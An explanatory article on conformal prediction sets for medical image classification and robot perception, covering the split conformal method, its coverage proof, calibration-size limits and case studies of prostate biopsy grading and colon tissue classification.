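# Prediction sets for medical diagnosis and robot perception: why they are sought and what has been shown

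## What a prediction set is and why one answer can be unsafe

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs of skin lesions, into a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers return one class per input. A prediction set instead lists every class that is plausible for that input. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true class, and the user chooses a target in advance, such as 90%. Conformal prediction turns the scores of any classifier into prediction sets with a guaranteed average coverage. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed it between 1996 and 1999. Researchers have since tried it on tissue slides, skin photographs and camera images from mobile robots, where a wrong answer can injure someone.

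### The class in second place

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe a remote doctor who uses an image classifier to help judge a skin condition from an uploaded photograph. If the classifier gives a moderate probability to a rare but deadly condition, the doctor may want to send the patient straight to a specialist rather than to a primary care physician first. But if that condition ranks second and the software displays only the top class, the doctor won't see it and won't know to consider the referral.

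This can happen even with a good classifier. Suppose the features in the photograph occur more often with psoriasis than with melanoma, so "psoriasis" is the best single guess. Missing a melanoma would still delay treatment that depends on early detection, so the doctor may do better to follow up the less likely diagnosis. A robot can face the same problem with no person there to reconsider the label. Suppose its camera software ranks "plastic bag" just above "pedestrian" for an object ahead. If it passes only the top label to the software that plans the robot's movements, nothing in that label would make the robot brake.

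*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) compares three outputs for a patient who may have disease A, B, C or D. If the output is only "B", the doctor can't tell how far to trust it. "B, with probability 75%" is more useful, provided that the 75% is right. The set {B, D} at a 95% level also shows the doctor the alternative, so the doctor can order the test that distinguishes B from D.

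The proviso about the 75% matters because a network's probabilities may not be calibrated, meaning that they may not match observed frequencies. If a weather service forecasts rain with a probability between 70% and 80% on 50 days of the year, about 38 of those days should be wet. Bellotti and Zhao remark that if only 20 were, nobody should trust the forecasts. Neural networks usually produce their probabilities with a formula called softmax, which divides e^z, where z is the network's raw output for a class, by the sum of e^z over all classes. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't tie them to how often the network is right. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) note in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* that deep networks often produce overconfident outputs. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues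 (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, count poor calibration among the reasons why such models can be dangerous in clinical decisions. A melanoma risk displayed as 3% could actually be several times higher without any sign of this on the display.

A prediction set lets the user act on both what it contains and what it leaves out. If a mole's set contains only the benign class, the doctor may send the patient home. If it also contains melanoma, a biopsy is the natural next step. If it contains most of the possible diagnoses, the sensible course is deferral, which means passing the case to a human or using a safe fallback. A robot's fallback is to slow down, stop or call an operator. Kladny and colleagues mention similar uses for reliable uncertainty estimates in a clinic, where they could help set thresholds for immediate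 action, further tests or monitoring only, and flag cases for human review. Hullman and colleagues also observe that without a list, the possibilities a hurried doctor considers may depend on which cases that doctor has seen recently.

### Split conformal prediction in one example

The version in general use is split conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman, Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou introduced in 2002. The original method, now known as full conformal prediction, refits the model for every candidate class of every new case, which is impractical for a large network. The split version fits the model once, on one part of the labelled data, and uses the other part, the calibration set, only to set a threshold. The calibration set stays out of training because a model tends to fit its own training cases too closely, so a threshold taken from those cases would probably be too low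 for new ones (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*).

Suppose a skin clinic has a classifier with four classes: nevus (an ordinary mole), melanoma, keratosis (a benign scaly growth) and other. The clinic also has 19 labelled photographs that were not used in training. It sets the target error rate, written α, at 0.1, so a set may miss the true class in one case out of ten. The numbers are invented, but the steps follow *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021).

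1. For each of the 19 photographs, take the probability that the classifier gave to the true class and subtract it from 1. The result is a nonconformity score, a number for how badly a class fits an input. A melanoma that received probability 0.95 for melanoma scores 0.05. One that received only 0.10 scores 0.90.
2. Sort the 19 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 18th smallest as the threshold. The position comes from (1 − α)(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases: 0.9 × 20 = 18. Let the score in that position be 0.80.
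4. For a new lesion, compute the score of every class and keep each class that scores 0.80 or less. That is the same as keeping every class with a probability of at least 0.20.

A new lesion now comes in:

| Class | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes |
| Melanoma | 0.30 | 0.70 | yes |
| Keratosis | 0.10 | 0.90 | no |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.95 | no |

The set is {nevus, melanoma}. A single answer would have been "nevus", which would have left out melanoma. With the same threshold, a clearer photograph with a probability of 0.92 for nevus gets the set {nevus}, while a blurred one with probabilities of 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20 keeps all four classes.

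### Why the guarantee holds

The argument needs one assumption about the data, exchangeability. A sequence of cases is exchangeable if no reordering changes its joint distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool of patients. Exchangeability is therefore a weaker assumption than the usual one in statistics, that data are independent and identically distributed.

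Let S be the score of the new lesion's true class. S has a definite value, but it is unknown at prediction time because the true class is unknown. None of the 20 cases (19 old and one new) was used in training, so the same fixed rule produces all 20 scores, and the scores are exchangeable because the cases are. If no two scores are equal, S is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when they are sorted.

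The set contains the true class exactly when S is no larger than the threshold, which is the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores. If S takes any position from 1 to 18, at most 17 calibration scores lie below it, so the threshold lies above it and the set contains the true class. If S takes position 19 or 20, at least 18 calibration scores lie below it, including the threshold, so the set excludes the true class. The 20 positions are equally likely and 18 of them lead to coverage, so the probability of coverage is 18/20, or 90%.

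That is the whole proof. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives it in a few lines for the general case and credits the result to the 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues. For n calibration cases and a target error rate α, let k be (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number, and let q be the k-th smallest calibration score. With s(x, y) for the score of class y on input x, the prediction set is

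C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ q },

and under exchangeability

P(true class in C) ≥ 1 − α.

If no scores are tied, the coverage is exactly k/(n + 1), which exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties can only increase the coverage.

The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new case along with the calibration cases. With 20 calibration cases, taking 90% of 20 would give the 18th smallest score, but coverage would be only 18/21, or 85.7%. Taking 90% of 21 and rounding up gives the 19th smallest score, for a coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%.

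The proof does not depend on the quality of the classifier or the shape of the data distribution. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. Each set would then be a random selection of classes, large enough on average to keep the coverage. However, the probability in the formula is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new patients, so a clinic's particular 19 photographs may give it coverage well under 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates advise that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes.

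### How few calibration cases are too few

The threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, so k cannot be larger than n. Written out, (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A target of 90% needs at least 9 calibration cases, 95% needs 19, 99% needs 99 and 99.9% needs 999. With fewer cases, the rank of the score needed for the threshold is higher than the number of scores available. By convention the threshold is then infinite, so the method returns every class for every input, even a clear photograph. The guarantee still holds, but the prediction sets rule nothing out.

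Having only the minimum number of calibration examples is also risky, because the threshold is then the largest calibration score and one odd case can decide it. If the clinic with 19 photographs raised its target from 90% to 95%, it would have to use the 19th score. If that score came from a mislabelled photograph whose recorded class received a probability of 0.01, every later prediction set would include all classes with a probability of at least 0.01. High coverage targets are natural where mistakes kill, but they require more labelled data, which Kladny and colleagues point out are often scarce in medicine.

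### An average over whom

The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over all cases that may hide large differences between groups. If 100 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, sets that contain the right class for the other 900 lesions but miss every melanoma still have 90% coverage. The theorem allows this outcome, and later cases in medicine show milder forms of it in real groups of patients.

Class-conditional coverage is the stricter requirement that the rate hold within each true class:

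P(true class in C | true class is y) ≥ 1 − α, for every class y.

Angelopoulos and Bates use a medical classifier with the classes "normal" and "cancer" to explain why someone would want a coverage guarantee for each class. To get one, the user calibrates each class separately, computing the melanoma threshold only from melanomas, the nevus threshold only from nevi, and likewise for every other class. A class enters the set if its score is within its own threshold. If the thresholds are 0.92 for melanoma and 0.60 for nevus, melanoma enters the set at any probability of 0.08 or more, while nevus needs at least 0.40. A lesion with 0.85 for nevus and 0.10 for melanoma would get {nevus} from the pooled threshold of the earlier example, but gets {nevus, melanoma} here. As a result, more harmless moles will have melanoma in their sets. The minimum calibration size also applies to each class separately,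 so a clinic with only 8 melanomas in its calibration set and a 90% target would find melanoma in every set.

Coverage for each individual input would be stronger still, but no method can guarantee it without assumptions about the distribution. The 90% therefore describes how often such sets contain the true class in the long run, not the probability that a particular set does. For example, a procedure with a 90% guarantee can return a set of all four classes, which must contain the true one, or an empty set, which cannot. Hullman and colleagues find that applied papers occasionally describe split conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty, which they are not. Even Bellotti and Zhao incorrectly say that {B, D} means the disease is B or D with 95% probability.

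### Set size, empty sets and the choice of score

Coverage alone doesn't make prediction sets useful. A program can achieve 100% coverage by listing every class for every patient, or exactly 90% by ignoring the photograph and listing every class nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. Since coverage is fixed by construction, performance is judged by set size, the number of classes in a set. Bellotti and Zhao name mean set size as the typical measure. A better classifier produces smaller sets because it gives true classes lower scores, which lowers the threshold and excludes more classes.

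A set that contains the true class counts as a success for coverage, even if its other classes create extra work. Kladny and colleagues give an example from a colon tissue slide whose true class is normal mucosa, the healthy lining of the bowel. The set is {normal colon mucosa, cancer-associated stroma}, so a pathologist has to look again at healthy tissue. Smaller sets can reduce this work, but Angelopoulos and Bates also insist on adaptivity, meaning small sets for easy inputs and large ones for hard inputs. They warn that the procedure with the smallest average set size is not necessarily the best.

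Users tend to treat a single-class set as an answer they can act on, but 90% coverage across all sets does not guarantee that 90% of single-class sets are correct. If 60 of 100 lesions get a single-class set and all ten misses are among those 60, only 50 of the 60 single-class sets (83%) are correct. Measuring coverage separately for sets of one class, two classes and more is a simple way to check for this problem. Bounding the errors among the answers users act on is a separate task, called selective classification, with its own methods.

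A prediction set can be empty. Suppose the clinic gets a better classifier and the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.40, so that a class now needs a probability of at least 0.60. The lesion with 0.55 for nevus and 0.30 for melanoma then gets an empty set. This is a miss by definition and counts toward the 10% of misses allowed. It means that no class fits this photograph as well as the true class fits most calibration photographs. That is a reason to call a human, and it does not mean the lesion is harmless.

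How often this happens depends on the score. Three scores for classification recur in the medical and robotic studies:

- LAC, the least ambiguous set-valued classifier, uses one minus the probability of the class, as in the example. It gives the smallest sets on average, but according to Angelopoulos and Bates it tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. It can return empty sets.
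- APS, adaptive prediction sets, sorts the classes from most to least probable and scores each by the running total of probability down to and including that class. For the lesion in the table the scores are 0.55 for nevus, 0.85 for melanoma, 0.95 for keratosis and 1.00 for other. The usual rule adds classes in order until the total reaches the threshold. If calibration with these scores gave 0.90, nevus and melanoma would fall short at 0.85 and keratosis would come in as a third class. The top class always enters, so there are no empty sets, but the sets are often larger.
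- RAPS, regularized adaptive prediction sets, adds a penalty for classes far down the ranking, which trims the long tails that APS can produce.

The threshold in each case comes from the same rank calculation, so the marginal guarantee also holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the choice of score the most important decision in using the method, since a poor score leads to sets that are too large or uninformative.

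### How other measures of uncertainty compare

One could build a set directly from softmax probabilities by adding classes until their probabilities total 90%. This is the idea behind APS, and it would work if the probabilities were correct. They usually are not, so the set's true coverage could be far above or below 90%. Recalibrating the probabilities on held-out cases can help a great deal, but Hullman and colleagues judge that making them correct for many overlapping groups of patients at once takes more data than is practical when the list of classes is moderately long.

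Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and measure how much their outputs differ. Dropout, a variant that needs less computation, runs a single network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Wide disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because networks that learned from the same photographs can share the same mistake. No particular amount of disagreement corresponds to a known error rate. Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution over the network's parameters and update it with the data. The resulting probabilities are accurate if the prior and the model are correct, but Angelopoulos and Bates consider many of the assumptions unverifiable or false. These methods also require heavy computation for images.

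Conformal prediction can use any of these as its score, so none of them is a strict rival. Under certain technical conditions, a Bayesian model used in this way gives the smallest average sets of any conformal procedure at the chosen coverage. The approaches differ in what the user has to assume. Conformal prediction is called "distribution-free", but Angelopoulos and Bates give other statistical tools, such as permutation and rank tests, an equal claim to the term. The dissertation *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) therefore overstates a little when it calls conformal prediction the only framework that deserves it.

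A prediction set also doesn't show how likely each diagnosis is. If it lists nevus and melanoma, the doctor needs another rule for choosing between them. With a calibrated probability, the doctor could directly weigh the chance of melanoma against the drawbacks of a biopsy. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Kiyani and colleagues that prediction sets are the optimal aid for someone who wants to make the worst-case outcome as good as possible, but they doubt that every user wants this.

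The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which can fail under distribution shift, when the calibration data differ from the data met in use. Collecting more calibration data from the same source does not fix this. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a system that reads MRI scans, calibrated on half infants and half adults but used in a hospital where 95% of the patients are adults. They also imagine a vision system calibrated on images collected in the morning but used in the afternoon, when the light is different and more people are about. In both cases the new input is no longer equally likely to take any position in the ranking, so the proof no longer holds. Some corrections give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, but their guarantee requires knowing how the inputs have changed and that the relation between input and class has stayed the same.

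## Prostate biopsies in Stockholm

More than two million men in the EU and the United States have a prostate biopsy each year, according to the study protocol *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*. A pathologist examines the thin cores of tissue, decides whether each one contains cancer, and grades any cancer from 1 to 5 on the International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) scale, where 5 is the most aggressive. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) built prediction sets for both tasks.

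Their slides came from STHLM3, a screening trial of men aged 50 to 69 that ran in Stockholm from 2012 to 2015. They used 7,788 biopsies from 1,192 men to build the system, 6,951 for training and 837 for calibration. They then tested it on 3,059 biopsies from 676 men, in six sets:

| Test set | Biopsies | What is particular about it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 794 | Same laboratory and scanners as the training data, different men |
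| Reference panel | 87 | 23 specialist pathologists graded every biopsy |
| New scanner | 449 | Each slide scanned on two makes of scanner |
| Karolinska University Hospital | 330 | New laboratory and scanner |
| Stavanger University Hospital, Norway | 1,220 | New laboratory, scanner and pathologists |
| Rare tissue | 179 | Benign tissue that resembles cancer, and unusual cancers |

The classifier used thirty neural networks to label small patches of each image as benign or malignant, and another thirty to sort patches by Gleason pattern, the arrangement of cancerous glands on which the grade depends. Another model then combined the patch results into probabilities for the whole biopsy. The team calibrated each class separately.

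### One error in 794

On the baseline set, the classifier alone was wrong about 14 biopsies (2%), missing 10 cancers and raising 4 false alarms. With prediction sets at a 99.9% confidence level, the only error was one cancer labelled benign. Another 618 biopsies (78%) got a correct single-class set, and 175 (22%) got a set with both classes, which the team counted as flagged for a human. No set was empty.

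One error in 794 is 0.13%, close to the 0.1% that the setting allows, but one error is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The exact 95% interval is 0.003% to 0.7%. For the 354 cancers alone, which include the error, the upper limit is about 1.6%. Both intervals assume independent biopsies, but these came from 123 men, with several from each, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Showing that the true rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent biopsies with no errors.

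The 99.9% setting is doubtful. It needs at least 999 calibration cases in each class, and Olsson and colleagues had only 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers. With so few cases, the standard rule would have put both classes in every biopsy's prediction set.

Their Methods section suggests why this didn't happen. For each class, they computed a p-value, which they describe as the proportion of calibration cases with more extreme nonconformity scores than the new biopsy. They included a class in the set if its p-value was above 0.001. The standard formula also counts the new case, adding one to both the number of extreme scores and the total. With 366 calibration cancers, the standard p-value for cancer can't fall below 1/367, or 0.0027, so cancer would be in every set. Without adding one, the p-value is zero whenever a biopsy fits cancer worse than all 366 calibration cancers do, and cancer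 is left out of the set.

In effect, the threshold for each class was the score of its worst-fitting calibration biopsy. The ranking argument still gives a guarantee for that threshold, though a weaker one. A new cancer is equally likely to take any of 367 positions in the ranking, so the chance that it falls beyond the worst calibration cancer is 1/367, or 0.27%. For a benign biopsy the chance is 1/472, or 0.21%. The sets therefore had a guarantee of about 99.7% for cancers and 99.8% for benign tissue, and a setting of 99.99% would have produced the same sets. At these rates one would expect about two errors on the baseline set, so the single error observed is unsurprising. The article doesn't discuss the minimum calibration size.

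### A set with both classes is not a diagnosis

In a yes-or-no task, the set {benign, cancer} can't be wrong because it contains every possible answer. The pathologist learns from it only that the classifier couldn't rule out either one. The fall from 14 errors to one should therefore be read alongside the 175 biopsies that got no answer.

With two classes and a score based on predicted probability, the method amounts to two cut-offs. It labels biopsies with a low probability of cancer as benign and those with a high probability as cancer, and sends the rest to a human. A laboratory could choose such cut-offs without conformal prediction, but it would then lack a rule that ties them to an error rate. Olsson and colleagues compared their sets with a classifier that had to answer every case, which doesn't show whether the conformal rule works better than any other sensible rule for declining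 the hardest fifth of the cases.

The benefit to patients depends on who reads the flagged biopsies. To estimate the combined performance, the team assumed that the reader would be as accurate as an expert in urological pathology. Under that assumption, the area under the curve rose from 99.7% to 99.9%. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer ranks above a randomly chosen benign biopsy.

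A rough calculation shows how much the benefit depends on pathologists judging the flagged biopsies correctly. The prediction sets made 13 fewer errors than the classifier alone and passed 175 biopsies to a pathologist. If the pathologist misjudged 13 of those 175, or 7.4%, the combination would make as many errors as the classifier alone. The article cites a 2% error rate for pathologists, which would mean three or four errors among the flagged biopsies and a real improvement. But that rate is for ordinary work, and the flagged biopsies are probably harder than average. The article also compares the sets' 0.1% error rate with the pathologists' 2%, which is unfair because pathologists can't leave a fifth of their cases undecided. The guarantee applies to all biopsies together, not to the single-class answers that a laboratory would act on.

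On rare tissue, the classifier alone was wrong about 44 of the 179 biopsies (25%). Prediction sets reduced the errors to 3 (2%) but flagged 143 biopsies (80%). The 2% error rate is still well above the 0.1% that the setting allows. The system correctly gave a single class for the remaining 33 biopsies, all of them cancers. The classifier alone had been right about 74 of the 108 benign biopsies that resembled cancer, but the prediction sets gave none of them the single answer "benign". The system flagged 106 and labelled the other two as cancer. Both came from Cowper's glands, normal glands that can be mistaken for a tumour.

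The sets passed biopsies to a human far more often here than on the baseline, which is sensible for unfamiliar tissue, but they can't be relied on to detect it. Olsson and colleagues write that an empty set typically means the biopsy was very different from the training data, yet none of the 179 rare biopsies got one. An empty set requires both classes to be excluded, and at such a high confidence level a class is excluded only if it fits worse than every calibration case. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), Jessica Hullman criticises medical papers that describe the nonconformity score as a measure of how strange a new case is. The score comes from the model, which can assign high confidence to the wrong class when tissue is absent from its training data, as it did with the two Cowper's glands.

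### Grading the cancers

Prediction sets are a more natural fit for grading, because a set such as {2, 3} still helps the doctor by ruling out three grades. Grading is also harder, and the classifier alone chose the wrong grade for 117 of the 354 baseline cancers (33%). The team tried confidence levels of 67% and 80%. They chose 67% because experts had earlier defined a consensus grade as agreement by two-thirds of a panel.

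| Result for the 354 cancers | Classifier alone | 67% | 80% | 85% for grade 1, 67% for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct single grade | 237 | 174 | 132 | 168 |
| Several grades, including the true one | – | 72 | 153 | 110 |
| Wrong | 117 | 98 | 62 | 70 |
| Empty set | – | 10 | 7 | 6 |

The article reports empty sets separately from errors. If both count as misses, coverage was 69% at the 67% level and 81% at the 80% level, so the method achieved the intended coverage on data from the same source. Raising the level to 80% meant that only 37% of the cancers got a correct single grade.

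Prediction sets at 67% confidence made more errors than the classifier alone on grade 1, the most common grade. The classifier was wrong about 26 of 172 grade 1 cancers (15%), while the sets were wrong about 49 (28%). The team calibrated each grade separately, and a 67% target allows a third of grade 1 cancers to be missed, so the threshold became strict enough to exclude answers that the classifier had been getting right. When classes differ greatly in difficulty, a single confidence level can therefore increase errors in the easier classes. For grades 2 to 5, where the classifier alone was wrong half the time, the same target reduced errors from 91 to 49. The team then raised the level to 85% for grade 1 only, which reduced its errors to 20.

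Because pathologists disagree about grades, the team also compared the sets with the grades given by the 23 specialists on the reference panel. The sets included 65% of the specialists' individual grades at the 67% level and 83% at the 80% level, with a median of two grades per set. Olsson and colleagues conclude that the system's uncertainty closely approximates the disagreement among pathologists. The averages are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, since sets that were too wide for easy biopsies and too narrow for disputed ones could produce the same averages.

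*LATA* (2026) provides more direct evidence of where the uncertainty lies, using a newer conformal method on another collection of prostate images. At a 90% target, 63% of the sets for non-cancerous tissue and 80% of those for Gleason pattern 5 contained only one class. For the ambiguous patterns 3 and 4, 60% to 68% of the sets contained two classes, usually patterns 3 and 4 together. Non-cancerous tissue and pattern 5 appeared in the same set in at most 2% of cases.

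### A new scanner and two new laboratories

The study's cleanest comparison tested the effect of changing scanners. The team trained the classifier only on images from Aperio scanners, then tested it on 449 slides scanned on both Aperio and Hamamatsu machines. The tissue was identical, so only the scanner could explain a difference. The prediction sets met their target coverage on Aperio images but missed the correct diagnosis more often than allowed on Hamamatsu images, at every confidence level. Coverage also failed at Karolinska University Hospital and in Stavanger, where the laboratory differed as well as the scanner. The main text plots these failures as curves but doesn't give the number of missed cancers at the 99.9% level, which a hospital would most want to know.

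The team proposed using such failures as a warning. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether chance could explain the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They estimated that the test needed 49 biopsies to detect the new scanner, 10 to detect the change at Karolinska and 12 for Stavanger. They got these numbers by repeatedly drawing stored slides at random, so the estimates measure the test's sensitivity when every slide comes from the new source. No hospital ran the test on patients as they arrived.

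It is unclear from the article whether the test needs the true diagnoses. The error curves do, because counting misses requires knowing the true class. The article describes the test as comparing "the distribution of the predictions" in the calibration and test data. Taken literally, that could mean the classifier's output probabilities, which are available without a pathologist. But the team used the test to check whether the sets were valid, which suggests that they compared the p-values of the true classes, and those require a diagnosis for every biopsy.

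The Aperio result also seems to favour using labels. Only 20% of the 449 slides were benign, compared with 56% of the 837 calibration biopsies. A difference that large should show up in the output probabilities even if the scanner stays the same, yet the test found no significant difference. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the article doesn't give the proportion of benign slides in the calibration set for this experiment. A hospital planning to copy the method should expect to need labelled slides. The team published its code and demonstration data as *heolss/Conformal_analyses*, which a laboratory could use to start trying either form of the test.

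### What monitoring would cost

Labels cost nothing extra while a pathologist still reads every slide. Once the software works alone, which is when monitoring matters most, the laboratory would have to pay pathologists to read a random sample of the biopsies that got a single class. Biopsies flagged with both classes don't help in counting misses, because their sets always contain the true class. If the true error rate among the single-class answers had risen to 1%, ten times the intended rate, the laboratory would need about 300 of these readings to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect a change sooner because it uses the whole distribution of scores and doesn't depend on rare misses.

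Monitoring without labels takes less work. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes the common approach, which is to track a single score for each input, such as the classifier's confidence, and raise an alarm when the scores stop resembling earlier ones. Such an alarm detects a change in the data, which may or may not have damaged coverage. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, a label-free test found a significant difference between two sets of lymphoma data, but the conformal model misclassified only 26 of the 789 new samples (3.3%) at a 95% confidence level. A hospital could also get such a false alarm if it began to receive more men with cancer. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore tests only whether the model's average error has risen too far.

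A hospital that tested a fresh batch every week at the usual 5% significance level would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing had changed. Olsson and colleagues mention that more refined tests might do better and cite one based on betting. Such a monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the hypothesis that new cases resemble the old ones. If nothing has changed, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. This protection against false alarms can delay the detection of real shifts. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* reports that the median delay of one such monitor grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal cases.

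An alarm doesn't correct the prediction sets, and recalibration needs labelled cases from the new source. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* used 1,000 labelled images from an outside dataset to recalibrate, and achieved coverage of 90.2% at a 90% target and 94.6% at a 95% target. For true 99.9% coverage on prostate biopsies, a new laboratory would need at least 999 benign biopsies and 999 cancers. Statistical corrections designed to need fewer labels may not be enough. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a pancreatic cancer model was applied to another group of patients, and coverage stayed near 85% at a 95% target even with a correction for the changed inputs.

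### Work since 2022

Olsson and colleagues write in a figure caption that they used the Stavanger slides, which were stored specimens, as "prospective validation", but in their discussion they write that they did no prospective validation. When Henrik Olsson completed his doctorate, Karolinska Institutet (2023) reported that the group was working on scanner calibration, more training data and automated quality control.

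In another retrospective study from the same institute, *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026), Ji, Zelic and colleagues tested a newer model, GleasonAI, on 10,366 archived biopsy cores collected from 1,028 patients across Sweden between 1998 and 2015. Its grading stayed stable across regions and over the 17 years, which suggests that better training can remove part of the problem that Olsson's team tried to detect. The model still missed 150 of 4,133 cancerous cores (3.6%) and flagged 481 of 6,233 benign ones as cancerous (7.7%). It assigned each core a single grade and systematically overestimated the probability of cancer.

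Xiaoyi Ji, the first author, discusses her wider doctoral work in Karolinska Institutet's *Thesis examines trustworthy AI in prostate cancer pathology in the clinic* (2026). She concludes that models can still behave differently with tissue images from another hospital, device or period, and that larger and more varied training data reduce this problem without fully solving it.

There is now prospective evidence for AI assistance in prostate pathology. The scoping review *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* cites CONFIDENT P and related studies as showing that assistance can reduce the use of extra tissue stains while keeping diagnosis safe. In another study it covers, 18 pathologists read 610 biopsies, and their sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6% with help from the program Paige Prostate. Olsson's study did not measure how accurately pathologists diagnose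 the biopsies that a conformal system hands back to them, and these results can't fill that gap because they concern AI assistance in general.

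## Skin lesions and tissue slides, where an average guarantee fails

In Stockholm, prediction sets met their targets on biopsies from the laboratory and scanners that had supplied the calibration data, but missed them on images from a new scanner. A hospital can also miss its target without changing scanners, because the 90% in the theorem is an average over all patients and all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. For one group of patients, or with an unlucky calibration set, the prediction sets can contain the right diagnosis less than 90% of the time.

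### Ten calibration cases

Kladny and colleagues measured how much coverage depends on the calibration set. Their data were a public collection of image patches from stained colon slides, each patch labelled with one of nine tissue types. They trained a classifier on 10,000 patches and divided the rest into two parts. They split one part into many calibration sets of 10 to 200 patches and used the other to measure the coverage each set produced.

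The target was 90% coverage, and the average over many calibration sets was above that, as the theorem requires. But 19% of the calibration sets with 10 patches gave coverage below 85%. Coverage that low stopped occurring only when the sets had 200 patches.

We can calculate this figure from the ranking argument without any experiment. With 10 calibration cases, the rank of the threshold is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, rounded up to 10, so the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. If all future patients stood in a line, ordered by the score of their true class from lowest to highest, coverage would be the share of patients before the threshold. Coverage is below 85% exactly when all ten calibration cases come from the first 85% of the line. Each case does so with probability 0.85, so for ten independent cases the probability is 0.85^10, or 0.197.

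The same reasoning works for any number of calibration cases n. If scores are never tied, each case's position along the line is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. Coverage is the k-th smallest of these n numbers, where k is the rank of the threshold. It therefore has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, which for 10 cases is Beta(10, 1). Its mean is k/(n + 1), the average coverage in the theorem. The table gives the results for a 90% target.

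| Calibration cases | Distribution of coverage | Average coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% | Coverage that 1 calibration set in 20 falls below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(10, 1) | 90.9% | 19.7% | 74.1% |
| 50 | Beta(46, 5) | 90.2% | 11.2% | 82.6% |
| 200 | Beta(181, 20) | 90.0% | 1.5% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 90.0% | about 1 in a million | 88.4% |

Kladny and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2026) that the usual guarantee depends on drawing a fresh calibration set before every round of predictions. A hospital is more likely to calibrate once and keep the threshold. If that calibration set happens to give coverage below the target, coverage stays low for all later patients until someone recalibrates.

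They also consider the guarantee for a single fixed calibration set useful only when the set is very large. Whether it must be very large depends on how far below the 90% target the hospital can accept coverage falling. With 200 cases, the chance that coverage is below 85% is only 1.5%. The chance that it is below 89% is still 14% even with 1,000 cases.

A hospital can guard against low coverage by choosing a higher rank for the threshold. With 200 calibration cases, the standard rule takes the 181st smallest score. Taking the 188th instead makes it at least 95% certain that coverage is 90% or more. Average coverage rises to 93.5%, so the sets are larger. This level of certainty requires at least 29 calibration cases, because with 28, even using the largest score leaves a 5.2% chance (0.9^28) that coverage is below 90%. Kladny and colleagues exempt several related methods from their criticism,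 among them risk-controlling prediction sets, which include a confidence level of this kind.

### Using the same labels twice

Split conformal prediction can't use the same labelled case for both training and calibration, which is a drawback when labels are scarce. Full conformal prediction uses every labelled case for both. The program adds a new photograph to the labelled data as a melanoma, refits the model, and includes melanoma in the prediction set unless the photograph fits much worse than the other cases. It repeats this for every other class. When the candidate class is the true one, the new case and the old cases have all influenced the model in the same way, so their scores are exchangeable.

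The refitting is practical if it covers only a small final layer of the network. Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) did this in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, using networks trained to match medical images with text. They tested nine tasks, including the colon tissue collection that Kladny's team used, prostate grading, eye disease and chest X-rays, and had at most 16 labelled images per class. Adapting the networks to the tasks raised accuracy by an average of 16.9 percentage points, but coverage fell below the target when they also used the same images to calibrate split conformal prediction. Full conformal prediction let them use the images for both purposes and keep the coverage guarantee, and it improved set efficiency by up to 27% over split conformal prediction.

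Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, made full conformal prediction fast enough for a thousand classes. They first discard very unlikely classes, then run the full procedure on the rest. This and a faster way of refitting reduced the time per image from an estimated 500 seconds to about 0.03 seconds. They tested the method on eleven non-medical image collections with an average of 16 calibration images per class, drawn at random 50 times for each collection. At a 90% target, coverage was at least 89.5% in 81.8% of runs, compared with 77.1% of runs for split conformal prediction.

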